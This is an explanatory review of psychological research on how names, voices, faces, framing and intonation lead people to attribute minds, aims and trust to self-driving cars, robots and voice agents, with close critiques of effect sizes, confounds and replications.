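# How faces, names, voices and other surface cues make machines seem purposeful

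## What a surface cue is and how its effect is measured

Two self-driving cars can drive in exactly the same way while one is silent and the other has a name and talks to its passenger in a human voice. When psychologists compare cars, robots or chatbots that differ in this way, people often attribute more of a mind to the machine with humanlike features, and sometimes judge it more competent or trustworthy. This tendency is a form of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics, especially a humanlike mind, to something that is not human. The question is how far such features also change what people think a machine is trying to do.

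A surface cue is a feature of how a machine looks, sounds or is introduced that doesn't change what the machine does. A delivery robot's painted eyes and first name are surface cues. The distinction is not always clear. Eyes that swivel towards the next turning are an informative cue, because a pedestrian can use them to predict where the robot will go. If a designer adds a name, a face and a voice together, nobody can separate their effects afterwards.

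Framing is what people hear or read about a machine before they meet it, such as a name, a backstory or a description. *The shaping of social perception by stimulus and knowledge cues* gives some reason to study framing alongside eyes and voices. It reports a brain-scanning experiment with human and robot avatars, in which the belief that an avatar had a human or an artificial origin affected activity in the networks people use to think about other minds more than the avatar's appearance did. That activity does not show which aims, if any, participants attributed to the avatars.

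Researchers often use the word "anthropomorphic" both for a robot with a face and for the person who sees a mind behind the face. In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) use "humanlikeness" for what a designer builds into a machine and "anthropomorphism" for what an observer infers about it. Either can occur without the other. People may see no mind behind a carefully modelled face, yet they attribute intentions and personalities to plain computers with no face.

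### Having aims, and having a particular aim

Attributing purpose to a machine can mean judging that it has aims at all or judging which aims it has, and the literature often merges the two. Schroeder, in *The Ordinary and Extraordinary Struggle of Social Life*, similarly distinguishes mind perception (attributing mental capacities to something) from mind reading (working out its mental states).

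In an example from Phillips and de Visser, a robot with humanlike eyes moves away when a person walks up to it. One onlooker concludes that the robot is frightened and getting itself out of danger, another that it is politely letting the person through. Both might give the robot the same rating for having aims, but they would expect it to act differently when the next person came along. A questionnaire on how much mind the robot has would not show this disagreement.

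### Agency and experience

Most of the questionnaires derive from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Its online surveys presented 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a chimpanzee, God and Kismet, a sociable robot that responds to people with gaze, facial expressions and babbling. Each survey covered one mental capacity or one personal judgment, and respondents compared the characters in 78 pairs. From 2,399 completed surveys, the researchers calculated each character's average on 18 mental capacities, then looked for capacities whose averages were correlated across characters.

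The capacities fell into two groups. Experience, the perceived capacity to feel, included 11 capacities, led by hunger, fear and pain, and accounted for 88% of the variance. Agency included the other seven (self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought) and accounted for 8%. The more agency respondents saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.22 for experience). Their reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26).

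Agency is usually defined as the perceived capacity to think, plan, intend and control oneself, which sounds close to having purposes, but the survey items used to measure it fit that idea less closely. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) gives the wording that respondents saw and each item's loadings, which show how closely the item tracks each dimension (1 would be a perfect match).

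| Capacity | What respondents compared | Loading on agency | Loading on experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | "making plans and working toward goal" | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Self-control | "exercising self-restraint over desires, emotions, or impulses" | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Thought | "thinking" | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Desire | "longing or hoping for things" | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Pain | "experiencing physical or emotional pain" | 0.41 | 0.89 |

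Of the agency items, planning is the closest to purpose. Self-control is less close, since a person can credit a machine with restraint without having a view about what it is trying to achieve. Desire belongs more to experience than to agency. None of the 18 items covers intending or what a character is aiming at. A cue may therefore raise a robot's agency score by making it seem more capable of memory or communication, without changing the aims it appears to have.

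Later instruments get somewhat closer. A 20-item scale by the psychologist Bertram Malle, reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *Dimensions of Mind Perception (MMP35)* (2025), includes "setting goals" and "planning for the future". Phillips and de Visser also list a 30-item questionnaire that covers intentions, but it measures how prone a person is to see them in technology, animals and nature generally, so it cannot measure the effect of a particular robot's voice.

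Psychologists still disagree about how many dimensions mind perception has. Malle's scale has five. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, call the conclusion that there are two premature. A 2022 paper by Tzelios and co-authors, summarized in the HRI Scale Database's *Unidimensional Mind Perception* (2025), presents evidence for just one. Part of the problem is that Gray and colleagues derived their dimensions by comparing beings as different as a frog and God. Those dimensions may not describe how opinions about a single robot vary from person to person, which is what an experiment on surface cues has to measure.

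### Isolating one cue

An ideal experiment compares two versions of a machine that differ in only one cue. The researcher assigns participants to a version at random, because some people see minds in machines far more readily than others do, and random assignment spreads them evenly between the groups. The machine must behave identically in both versions, because behaviour alone can suggest purpose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recounts a classic study in which people who watched triangles and circles move about a screen described pursuit, conflict and escape. To measure purpose attribution, the researcher would also need to ask participants whether they think the machine wants something and, separately, what they think it wants.

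The usual summary of the result is the effect size d, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread:

d = (average with the cue − average without it) / standard deviation

Suppose that 100 people rate a delivery robot's capacity to plan on a scale from 1 to 7, and half of them are first told that it has a name. The average rating is 4.6 with the name and 4.0 without it, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1.2. The effect size is then d = 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but even with a medium effect the two groups' ratings overlap a lot. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who was told the name will give a higher rating than a random person who wasn't only about 64% of the time. If the standard deviation were 0.8, the same 0.6-point gap would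 give d = 0.75, so values from a uniform student sample and a mixed online panel are not strictly comparable.

Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, came fairly close to the ideal in an online experiment. Everyone saw the same picture of NAO, a small humanoid robot, with one of two randomly assigned descriptions. Both were written to convey the same facts, but one suggested a rich mind and the other a poor one. The 77 people who had passed the attention checks rated the robot on the items from Gray and colleagues, adapted to apply to one robot instead of a pair. The richer description raised overall mind perception with a d of 0.76, though the team found no such effect when people later met the robot in person. The score combines all the capacities, so it does not show whether the robot seemed to have more aims. Another of the team's experiments changed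 several of NAO's behaviors at once (its gestures, gaze, phrasing and feedback), so it did not test a surface cue.

Here, a cue "inflates" ratings if they are higher than ratings of the same behaviour without the cue. This comparison shows that something other than the machine's behaviour changed people's judgment, but the higher rating may still be the more accurate one. If the delivery robot does plan its route several streets ahead, people who don't know its name may underrate it, and the name may happen to bring other people's ratings closer to the truth. To show that a rating is wrong, a researcher needs an independent account of what the machine can do. Schroeder asks for much the same before anyone calls people good or bad at reading human minds. Freire and colleagues, who catalogue 21 concerns about anthropomorphism, accept that some psychological descriptions of AI systems may be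 warranted.

### Knowledge about people, or social habit

Psychologists have two main explanations of why surface cues work. One, from *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007), treats anthropomorphism as an inference. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to explain unfamiliar things. The theory has three factors. "Elicited agent knowledge" is the knowledge about people that comes to mind and seems to apply, "effectance motivation" is the need to understand and deal effectively with one's surroundings, and "sociality motivation" is the wish for company. Surface cues act mainly through elicited agent knowledge. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* reports Epley's view that eyes or a voice can trigger an observer's idea of what is human.

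If this is right, people asked about a machine's mind should attribute more of one to it when it has humanlike features. The same voice should affect listeners more strongly if they are lonely or if the machine's behaviour makes no sense to them. Competing knowledge should weaken the effect. Phillips and de Visser describe an observer who knows robot design and infers that the "eyes" are there to put people at ease, not to help the robot see.

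In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argue that people can respond socially to computers without believing that computers have minds. On their view, people have learned social rules so thoroughly that a few cues lead them to apply the rules to computers without reflection. The evidence came from experiments in which participants applied gender stereotypes to computers and treated them with politeness and reciprocity. In a related study, *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, people who knew computers well judged computers' praise of others more valid than their self-praise, and treated different voices as distinct agents. Nass and Moon conclude that anthropomorphism cannot explain such results. Their account is usually called "computers are social actors".

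According to the three-factor theory, a voice changes what people believe about the machine. The social-habit account holds instead that it changes how people treat the machine, however experienced they are and even if they insist that a computer doesn't deserve such treatment. If the social-habit account is right, politeness towards a chatbot is poor evidence that the user thinks it wants anything.

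The best-known experiment behind the social-habit account has not held up well when repeated. In the original, published in 1994, a desktop computer taught Stanford students 20 facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Some students evaluated it on the same machine and others on an identical one in another room. People tend to be kinder when an interviewer asks about itself, and the students gave higher scores on the same computer (an average of 5.6) than on the other (4.5). Each group had only about ten students, and the reported statistics imply a very large effect, with a d of roughly 1.6. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original script with 132 participants and found an average of 5.7 in both conditions (d = −0.03). With a sample of that size, the result is compatible with a small effect in either direction but not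 with one close to the original. Both studies asked participants to rate the sessions on adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "warm", and neither measured whether they attributed goals to the computer.

Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once it becomes ordinary. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people were polite on both machines because they now assume computers share everything through the cloud. The averages fit this second explanation rather well, since both new groups scored close to the polite group of 1994. But the comparison is weak evidence because it spans nearly three decades, two countries and different hardware.

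Researchers have also tested these effects with robots and chatbots. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat a 1999 study from the same line of research. That attempt, a conceptual replication in human–robot interaction by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), failed. Results for chatbots are more mixed. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated an experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, humanlike style. The style still increased social presence, the sense of dealing with someone, but the effects were generally smaller than before. Beliefs about the source also seem to matter, which a purely automatic account does not easily explain. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found that the AI outperformed humans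 only when it was labelled as human.

Social habit may still partly explain how people respond to today's systems. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the early experiments typically used single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules and had no memory. A chatbot that recalls last week's conversation and adapts to its user provides far more cues that could trigger a social habit than the self-praising tutor of 1994 did.

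## A self-driving car with a name and a voice

Two of the psychologists behind the three-factor theory, Adam Waytz and Nicholas Epley, later studied self-driving cars. They reasoned that people would rather have a thoughtful cab driver than a thoughtless one, so a car that seems to have a mind should also seem better at driving. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley tested this idea on 100 people in a driving simulator. General Motors partly funded the study.

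The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three cars. The first was an ordinary car. The second could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter followed a script that described these features, suggested when to use them and explained what was about to happen. The third was the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice that followed the experimenter's script, adapted where necessary.

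Participants drove two courses of about six minutes each and rated the car between the two. Near the end of the second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. The researchers had designed this crash to be unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault, though one participant, in an ordinary car, avoided it.

Four questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10, measured how much of a humanlike mind people saw in the car:

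- how smart it was
- how well it could feel its surroundings
- how good it was at anticipating events
- how well it could plan a route

Someone could give the car the highest rating on all four questions without thinking that it wanted anything. Planning a route comes closest to purpose because a route has a destination, but the passenger chooses the destination, and a satellite navigation device also plans routes.

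The trust questions also leave out aims. Waytz and colleagues distinguish trust in someone's competence from trust in their benevolence, and they make a prediction only about competence. On their theory, a machine that seems to have a mind also seems better at its job, whatever the job is, so a military robot that appears to think should seem more lethal and more sinister.

| Measure | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Self-driving car with name and voice | Gap between the two self-driving cars |
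|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike mind (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 | d = 0.65 |
| Overall trust | −0.52 | 0.09 | 0.41 | d = 0.48 |
| Self-reported trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 | not significant (p = 0.14) |
| Behavioural trust | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 | d = 0.68 |
| Blame | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 | d = 0.44 |

Apart from the mind ratings, these figures are in standardized units, in which zero is roughly the average for all participants. Adding the name and voice to the self-driving car raised the mind rating by 1.44 points, less than half of the 3.23 points that self-driving added. It also raised overall trust and lowered blame. It did not significantly raise how much people liked the car or how much trust they reported in the questionnaire. If the name and voice had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap in reported trust that large about one time in seven.

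The published values of d are probably a little low, because they match a formula for experiments with two groups and this experiment had three. If the groups were about equal in size, the usual definition gives roughly 0.79 for the mind ratings and 0.57 for overall trust. The estimates are also imprecise, because each group had only about 33 people. The data are compatible with an effect on overall trust as small as 0.1 or as large as 1.1.

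### Staying calm in a crash as a sign of trust

Waytz and colleagues measured "behavioural trust" by how calmly people reacted to the collision, reasoning that people who trust a car should be more relaxed when something alarming happens. They compared each person's heart rate in the 20 seconds after the impact with a 45-second baseline taken after an earlier practice drive. They also filmed the participants and had 42 students each watch about half of the videos and rate how startled the participants looked. They put both measures on a common scale, reversed them so that calmer people scored higher, and averaged them.

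Heart rate has an advantage over a questionnaire because people cannot easily adjust it to please an experimenter. But the two reactions were only weakly correlated, at 0.28, so either one accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other.

It is also unclear whether calm reflects trust in the car's driving. People who drove the ordinary car themselves were about as calm as people in the plain self-driving car (p = 0.56). A friendly voice might relax someone in a crash as a passenger's company would, without changing their opinion of the car's abilities. The social-habit account would predict much the same. Inattention is a less likely explanation, since people in both self-driving cars looked away from the simulator less than 3% of the time.

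Overall trust, the headline measure, is the average of eight questionnaire items and two reactions to the simulated crash. Going by the published averages, those two of the ten components account for nearly half of the gap in overall trust between the self-driving cars. The evidence that a name and a voice made people more relaxed in the crash is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made people trust the car more.

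### What changed along with the name

The named car also had a gender and a voice, so the experiment cannot show which of the three mattered. The groups also differed in who spoke to them. The named car told its participants what was about to happen, while the experimenter gave much the same information to those in the plain self-driving car. This helped keep the information equal across the two groups, which a comparison with a silent car would not have done.

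That difference matters for the mind ratings because one of the four questions asked how well the car could anticipate what was about to happen, and Iris had been telling people what was about to happen. A higher rating on that question may simply reflect what they had heard the car do. In that respect the voice was more than a surface cue, because it gave the car an apparent ability that the plain version never displayed. A stricter control would have played the same recordings in both cars and told one group that the recordings came from the research team.

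Waytz and colleagues also tested whether mind ratings explained the increase in trust, with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They coded the ordinary car as 0, the plain self-driving car as 1 and Iris as 2, and found a clear indirect effect through mind ratings (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.55).

Most of the differences in that analysis, however, are between the ordinary car and the two self-driving cars. Of the 4.67 points that separate the ordinary car from Iris on the mind scale, self-driving accounts for 3.23. A car that steers itself will get higher ratings for planning and anticipation, and people will be more willing to let it drive. The result could therefore have been positive even if the name and voice had no effect. An analysis limited to the two self-driving cars would test the claim better, but it still would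 not show whether seeing a mind in the car leads people to trust it or the reverse. People answered the mind questions and most of the trust questions in the same sitting, and some may have rated the car smarter because they already trusted it.

### Later experiments on trust

A later study, *Anthropomorphic Design and Self-Reported Behavioral Trust* (Lawson-Guidigbe, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, 2023), compared three interfaces in a simulated self-driving car on a highway. The baseline used displays, alert tones and seat vibrations. The other two added an assistant that spoke in the first person, one with a voice alone and the other with a voice and a three-dimensional hologram. Participants played a game on a phone while the car drove, and took over when it asked them to. One request gave them 60 seconds' notice of a highway exit. Another followed a sensor failure in dense traffic and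 gave them 10 seconds.

Neither assistant produced a lasting advantage in trust. Before the training drives, the baseline group trusted the car more, with a score of 7 against 6 in both assistant groups, so the groups were not well matched. At the end, the scores were 8 for the baseline group and 7.5 for each assistant group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having an assistant did improve reaction times for one of the two takeover requests.

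The interfaces also did not differ significantly in how humanlike people found them, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a car does seem more human. One of the journal's reviewers also objected that the experimental group had only 12 participants. Lawson-Guidigbe and colleagues did find a modest correlation between seeing the system as humanlike and trusting it. Since the interfaces had not produced the differences in perceived humanlikeness, the correlation may mostly reflect differences among the raters. Such differences could also explain part of the link between mind ratings and trust in the Iris experiment.

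In *Artificial intelligence voice gender, gender role congruity, and trust in automated vehicles*, Zhang, Yang and Robert (2025) asked whether it matters if the voice's gender matches the driver's. According to the University of Michigan's *Sound familiar?* (2025), more than 300 US drivers watched six short videos of a self-driving car whose voice explained what the car was doing. After each video, they rated their cognitive trust (whether the car seemed smart and reliable) and affective trust (an emotional bond with it).

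People trusted the car more in both ways when the voice matched their gender and also fitted traditional gender roles. A voice that matched only their gender, or one that sounded close to their age, mainly increased affective trust. The university's account gives no effect sizes.

The gender of a voice is a purer surface cue than Iris's running commentary because it gives no information about how the car drives. The result also suggests that the same voice can affect listeners differently. Iris sounded female and about half of the participants were women, so the published effect may be an average across listeners who responded differently. Neither follow-up measured whether people attributed purpose to the car. The drivers who watched the videos rated trust, and the trust questions in the hologram study were about the car's safety, performance and usefulness.

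### Blame for a crash the car could not avoid

In the Iris experiment, self-driving greatly increased blame (d = 1.29), and the name and voice removed about a third of the increase. The blame score averaged six answers. Only two were about the car itself (how responsible it was and whether it should be destroyed), and the others were about its designers, its engineer and the company. A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people blamed Iris itself less.

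Waytz and colleagues explain the result by perceived competence. When another vehicle hits a driver who seems capable, people readily attribute the accident to the other vehicle. This explanation depends on the car being blameless, and the researchers say they would have expected people to give Iris more credit if the car had avoided the crash. They did not test a crash that the car caused. In that case, a car that seemed more capable might seem less likely to have made a mistake, or more responsible for it.

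*"Warning!" Benefits and Pitfalls of Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicle Informational Assistants* (Wallbridge, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also studied an unavoidable crash, but used a larger sample and separated the cues more. In the first experiment, 296 people watched an animation filmed from the driver's seat of a self-driving car. The car follows a bus, waits behind it at a stop and starts to overtake. A pedestrian then steps out from in front of the bus, too late for the car to stop, and suffers minor injuries.

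The researchers varied the car's speech and whether a small humanoid robot appeared on the dashboard. The car was silent, spoke about itself in the third person ("this vehicle") or spoke in the first person ("I am"). The two spoken versions used the same synthetic voice and conveyed the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of the manner of speaking fairly well.

The robot made no significant difference to blame or to three measures of trust. Speaking style had a small-to-medium effect on blame (f = 0.20, where 0.10 is small and 0.25 is medium), but only third-person speech reduced blame reliably compared with silence (p = 0.002). If blame fell because the car seemed to have a mind, first-person speech should have worked at least as well. A simpler explanation is that blame fell because people heard what the car was doing, although the researchers reported no significant difference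 in blame between the two spoken versions.

*Towards Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicles*, by Wallbridge, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, is an interim report on 147 participants in the same project. They found that first-person speech made the car seem warmer, with an average score of 89, compared with 49 for third-person speech and 45 for silence. It also reduced discomfort, but there was no sign that it affected trust. The researchers note that the robot appeared only in a video, which may have weakened its effect compared with a robot in the room.

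Two further experiments gave little support to the idea that humanlike cues protect a car from blame. In one, the assistant used more cautious language. The robot increased trust on one measure, especially with first-person speech, but blame did not change. In the other, participants first saw the car deal safely with several parked buses. Wallbridge and colleagues report that trust rose with each success and fell sharply after the accident, whatever the assistant looked or sounded like. They also cite earlier studies in which a robot in the car raised ratings of competence or trust, but nothing went wrong on those journeys.

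A name may still soften moral judgments. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023) gave 755 people descriptions of fatal accidents in which either the person in the car or one or more pedestrians had to die. Some read about a human driver, some about an autonomous vehicle, and some about a vehicle controlled by an intelligent driving system called "Alina". Participants rated the choice from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable).

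The average rating was 3.39 for the human, 3.11 for Alina and 2.86 for the unnamed vehicle. The gap between the two vehicles (a d of roughly 0.3) was nearly half the gap between the unnamed vehicle and the human driver. The choices and their consequences were the same in every condition, and no condition included a voice, so neither can explain the difference. But Alina was also described as an intelligent driving system, so this is not quite a test of a name alone. The researchers also didn't measure what sort of mind or aims people attributed to Alina. They asked whether an action was justified, which is related to blame but not the same.

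Humanlike design can also make people hold a car more responsible for an accident. In *From Cute to Incompetent*, Messer, Pape and colleagues report that a baby-faced front led people to assign less responsibility to a partly automated car but more to a fully autonomous one.

### A voice that says what the car is trying to do

The closest thing to purpose attribution in these experiments came up by accident, in comments participants left at the end of the first overtaking study. In both spoken versions, the assistant kept repeating that it was looking for opportunities to overtake the bus. Some participants were worried by what they thought the car wanted. One asked why the system kept trying even after the bus had slowed down for a lower speed limit.

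The participants who thought the car was eager to overtake got that impression from the content of the speech. The third-person assistant stated the same aim as the first-person one, and the silent car drove identically without stating any. Wallbridge and colleagues suspected that this apparent eagerness had affected trust and blame, so they made the language more cautious in the next experiment. They did not systematically ask participants what the car was trying to do, so nobody knows how many shared the worry, or whether a robot or first-person speech made it more common.

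A stated aim is useful to a passenger only if the voice has access to the car's actual plans. Hardin (2026) argues in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* that it usually doesn't. Most in-car agents in the research literature are separate from the system that drives, although designers often present them as the car itself. In the simplest arrangement, the agent can only watch what the car does and offer an explanation, as another passenger might, but its explanation carries more authority because it seems to come from the car.

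Characters already on the market, such as NIO's NOMI, Mercedes-Benz's MBUX Virtual Assistant and MINI's Spike, mostly handle infotainment. Hardin expects such agents to take on more of the driving side. The answers of an agent connected to the driving system could be an informative cue, because asking it "what are you about to do?" would help the passenger predict the car's behavior. But if the agent can also influence the driving, a passenger who grumbles about the car's caution might prompt it to drive more aggressively.

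Iris had no such connection either. Its voice was a set of recordings played at set times, and it sounded well informed because the researchers had planned the course. Hardin worries that people who discover such a gap in a real car will feel deceived, but acknowledges that researchers have not yet studied how they react. Using separate voice agents for driving and infotainment may not prevent the confusion. Hardin cites one experiment that did this and found no significant difference in trust. Hardin proposes testing agents with no link, a partial link or a full link to the driving system. Researchers would tell some of the passengers during the drive which kind they have, and measure how their trust and sense of risk change.

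## A human voice reading text written by a computer

Iris's voice came with a name, a gender and announcements about the drive. In *Mistaking Minds and Machines* (2016), Schroeder and Epley separated the voice from the words by keeping a script the same and varying whether participants read it, heard it or watched someone perform it. Participants then judged whether a person or a computer had written the script.

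The listeners knew that an actor was reading the script aloud. The actor's voice was therefore no evidence that a person had written the script, since an actor can read a computer's text as easily as a person's.

### Hearing a person and seeing one

The script in Experiment 2 came from a program that generates mock academic prose. Most readers correctly answered that a computer had written it, but most listeners got this wrong.

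| How participants received the script | Thought a person wrote it | Difference from text alone (approximate d) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 32.3% | |
| Subtitled video | 39.3% | 0.17 |
| Video with sound | 40.0% | 0.18 |
| Audio | 60.0% | 0.63 |

An either-or answer has no spread of ratings to divide by, so the last column uses a standard conversion from percentages:

d ≈ (√3 / π) × ln(odds with the cue / odds without it)

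The odds of answering "a person" were 1.5 among listeners (60.0 to 40.0) and 0.48 among readers (32.3 to 67.7). The odds ratio is about 3.1, and its natural logarithm, 1.15, converts to a d of 0.63. Iris's name and voice had an effect of about the same size on mind ratings (d = 0.65), although a guess about an author and a rating of a car are very different measures.

Some participants watched a subtitled video of a person performing the script, without hearing the voice. They were not reliably more likely than readers to infer a human author, so seeing a person added little.

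The result for the video with sound is harder to explain, because only 40.0% of the participants who both saw and heard the speaker thought a person had written the script. If a voice were enough to suggest a mind behind the words, they should have answered much as the listeners did. Perhaps seeing an actor reminded them that someone else had supplied the words, while people who heard only a voice more easily confused the speaker with the author, but Experiment 2 cannot confirm this. Its results do suggest that hearing a person matters more than seeing one, although the effect of hearing may largely disappear when people can also see the speaker.

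In Experiments 1 and 3, listeners were also more likely than readers to infer a human author. Across the series, this held for scripts written by people and for scripts written by computers. A voice therefore made people more likely to answer "a person" but no better at telling the two kinds of script apart. For example, if a voice added 20 percentage points to that answer for both kinds, a listener judging 100 scripts of each would correctly identify 20 more human scripts than a reader would, but misjudge 20 more computer ones. The listener and the reader would be right equally often.

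Unlike most experiments on surface cues, Experiment 2 had a known correct answer, so a listener who inferred a human author was wrong.

### Lively and flat readings

Unlike text, a human voice has a sex, an age and an accent, and it shows that at least one person was involved. Experiment 4 tested whether the way a person reads is the feature that affects who people think wrote the script. One group heard a lively reading, with the changes of pace and intonation of natural speech, another heard a flat reading, and a third read the script as text. All three groups then judged whether a person or a computer had written it.

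After the lively reading, 65.0% thought that a person had written the script, compared with 50.3% after the flat reading and 47.2% for the text. By the same conversion, the lively reading had an advantage of about 0.33 over the flat one, while the flat reading had an advantage of only 0.07 over the text. Both readings used a human voice, so a human voice alone cannot explain the lively reading's advantage.

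Schroeder and Epley then found that variation in pitch accounted for the difference in people's judgments of the two readings. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between the readings, because a lively reader also varies speed, pauses and emphasis, which tend to change along with pitch. A stricter test would use software to flatten the pitch of one recording and leave everything else unchanged.

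Schroeder and Epley propose that people hear intonation as a sign of thinking in progress. Speakers slow down when they search for a word and stress the part of a sentence that matters to them, so the sound of speech normally carries traces of their thinking that a transcript removes.

In these experiments the voice carried real traces of the actor's thinking, because an actor has to decide what a sentence means, or might mean, to read it with the right emphasis. Listeners seem to have credited that thinking to the author. With mock academic prose, good phrasing may also have made the nonsense easier to follow. If so, listeners may have inferred a human author because the text seemed more coherent, without hearing any thinking in the voice.

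The result fits the three-factor theory better than the social-habit account. Participants explicitly chose between a person and a computer, and the voice changed which one they chose, so they were not being polite to a machine out of habit.

Even so, believing that a person wrote a text is different from attributing a purpose to that person. Someone may decide that a person wrote the mock academic prose without knowing whether the writer wanted to inform colleagues or impress them. Schroeder and Epley did not ask participants what the author was trying to do. All the voices they used were human, and they did not ask participants to judge a machine speaking for itself.

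### Synthetic voices with more and less expression

A voice assistant's intonation comes from software, unlike the actor's. No experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison of lively and flat readings with a synthetic voice and asked listeners about its mind or intentions. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) describes existing evaluations of voice systems as narrow, with clear gaps in research on how people perceive systems that can listen and speak at the same time.

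*Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest in design. In it, 212 people interacted with an agent that recommended a camera through text, a standard synthetic voice, or a synthetic voice whose intonation matched which information was new to the user and which was already known. People who heard the matched intonation liked the brand more than people who read text, and in a mediation analysis, this difference was partly explained by the voice seeming more human.

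That result agrees with Schroeder and Epley, but the reported advantage is over text, and only a comparison with the standard voice would isolate the effect of intonation. The main outcome was people's attitude to the brand. A question about what the agent was trying to do would have been easy to add, since it had the obvious aim of recommending a product.

In *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?*, Chen, Pell and Jiang (2025) used a commercial voice assistant to clone human speakers' voices, so that each had an artificial counterpart. Forty native speakers of Chinese rated 320 recordings of short factual statements, spoken in a confident or doubtful tone, on 16 scales. They rated the human voices far higher on humanlikeness (d = 1.36), animateness (1.16) and emotional richness (1.06), and moderately higher on trustworthiness (0.60). They also rated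 the clones as more monotonous (1.00).

Recordings that sounded more confident also sounded more human, and this relationship was 2.75 times as steep for the clones as for the human voices. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that a confident tone helps artificial voices more. But the human voices already scored higher on humanlikeness, so they had less room to improve. The analysis also used listeners' ratings of how confident each recording sounded, not the tone that the speaker or the software had been set to produce, so listeners who liked a recording may have rated it higher on both scales.

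In another analysis, however, Chen and colleagues reduced the ratings to a few underlying dimensions, including two they called "social appeal" and "vocal expressiveness". More expressive human voices had more social appeal, but expressiveness and appeal were unrelated for the clones. The gap in appeal between human and artificial voices grew from a d of 0.90 among the least expressive recordings to 1.41 among the most expressive. Chen and colleagues conclude that listeners treat AI voices as members of an out-group, much as they may treat speakers with a foreign accent, and so give them less credit for expression.

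This seems to contradict the idea that lively intonation will make a machine seem more mindful, but it does not test that idea directly. The "expressiveness" dimension mostly reflected how fast, loud, squeaky, dominant and confident a voice sounded, which is not what distinguished the actors' lively and flat readings. A doubtful tone is also different from a flat one, and if listeners treat intonation as a sign of thinking, audible hesitation might even suggest thought. None of the 16 scales measured whether a voice seemed to have a mind or aims. The closest, animateness, ran from "no vitality at all" to "full of vitality".

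Intonation is also difficult to vary on its own. In an experiment described in the Max Planck Society's *Human or machine?*, 40 German speakers rated computer-generated voices as sounding less human than human ones. The two kinds of voice differed in timbre as well as intonation, so either could have affected the ratings. *Talking body*, an experiment that varied both the body and the voice of an artificial agent, has a similar limitation. Participants found an old and noticeably artificial voice less humanlike than two better ones, but the old voice was worse in more ways than intonation.

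### Expecting machines to sound flat

A simpler explanation of the lively reading's advantage is that people expected computers to be monotonous. On this view, listeners guessed that a person had written the text because the actor's voice didn't match their idea of a machine, not because they heard thinking in it.

A 2025 experiment with synthetic voices gives this some support. Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri played people human and synthetic voices expressing different emotions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2025), the synthetic voices fooled most participants, possibly because the participants expected such voices to be emotionless. If lively intonation works by surprising people who expect a flat machine voice, its effect should shrink as they get used to expressive assistants, whereas familiarity should matter less if people hear the intonation as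 thinking. The recordings of 2016 cannot show which explanation is right, because few people then had regular contact with a machine that spoke expressively.

What listeners are told about a speaker also strongly affects how they respond. Fan and Liu (2025), in *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, played 53 adults the same set of emotional recordings, half human and half synthetic. They told one group that every recording was human and the other that every recording was AI-generated. The group told that the recordings were human gave trust ratings 1.16 points higher on a seven-point scale, and empathy ratings 1.25 points higher. The label affected trust most when the speaker sounded angry (d = 1.37) and less when the speaker sounded sad (0.73) or happy (0.57).

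Schroeder and Epley's participants knew that the voice was human and had to guess whether a person or a computer wrote the words. People using a voice assistant usually know that both the voice and the words come from a machine. Fan and Liu's result suggests that this knowledge lowers trust, whatever the voice sounds like, though intonation may still affect people who know they are hearing a machine. Listeners also trusted neutral recordings more than angry ones, so more emotion did not always mean more trust.

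### From sounding human to seeming to feel or care

*EmoACT* (2025) did use a questionnaire on agency and experience to compare a basic robot with two emotional versions, one of which displayed emotions more often. The more expressive version scored higher than the basic robot on experience overall and on three of the four experience questions. The less expressive version differed from the basic robot mainly on agency. The emotional displays combined the voice with other cues, so the results don't isolate the voice's effect. The clearest gain was also in the robot's perceived capacity to feel, which is weak evidence about what it seemed to be trying to achieve.

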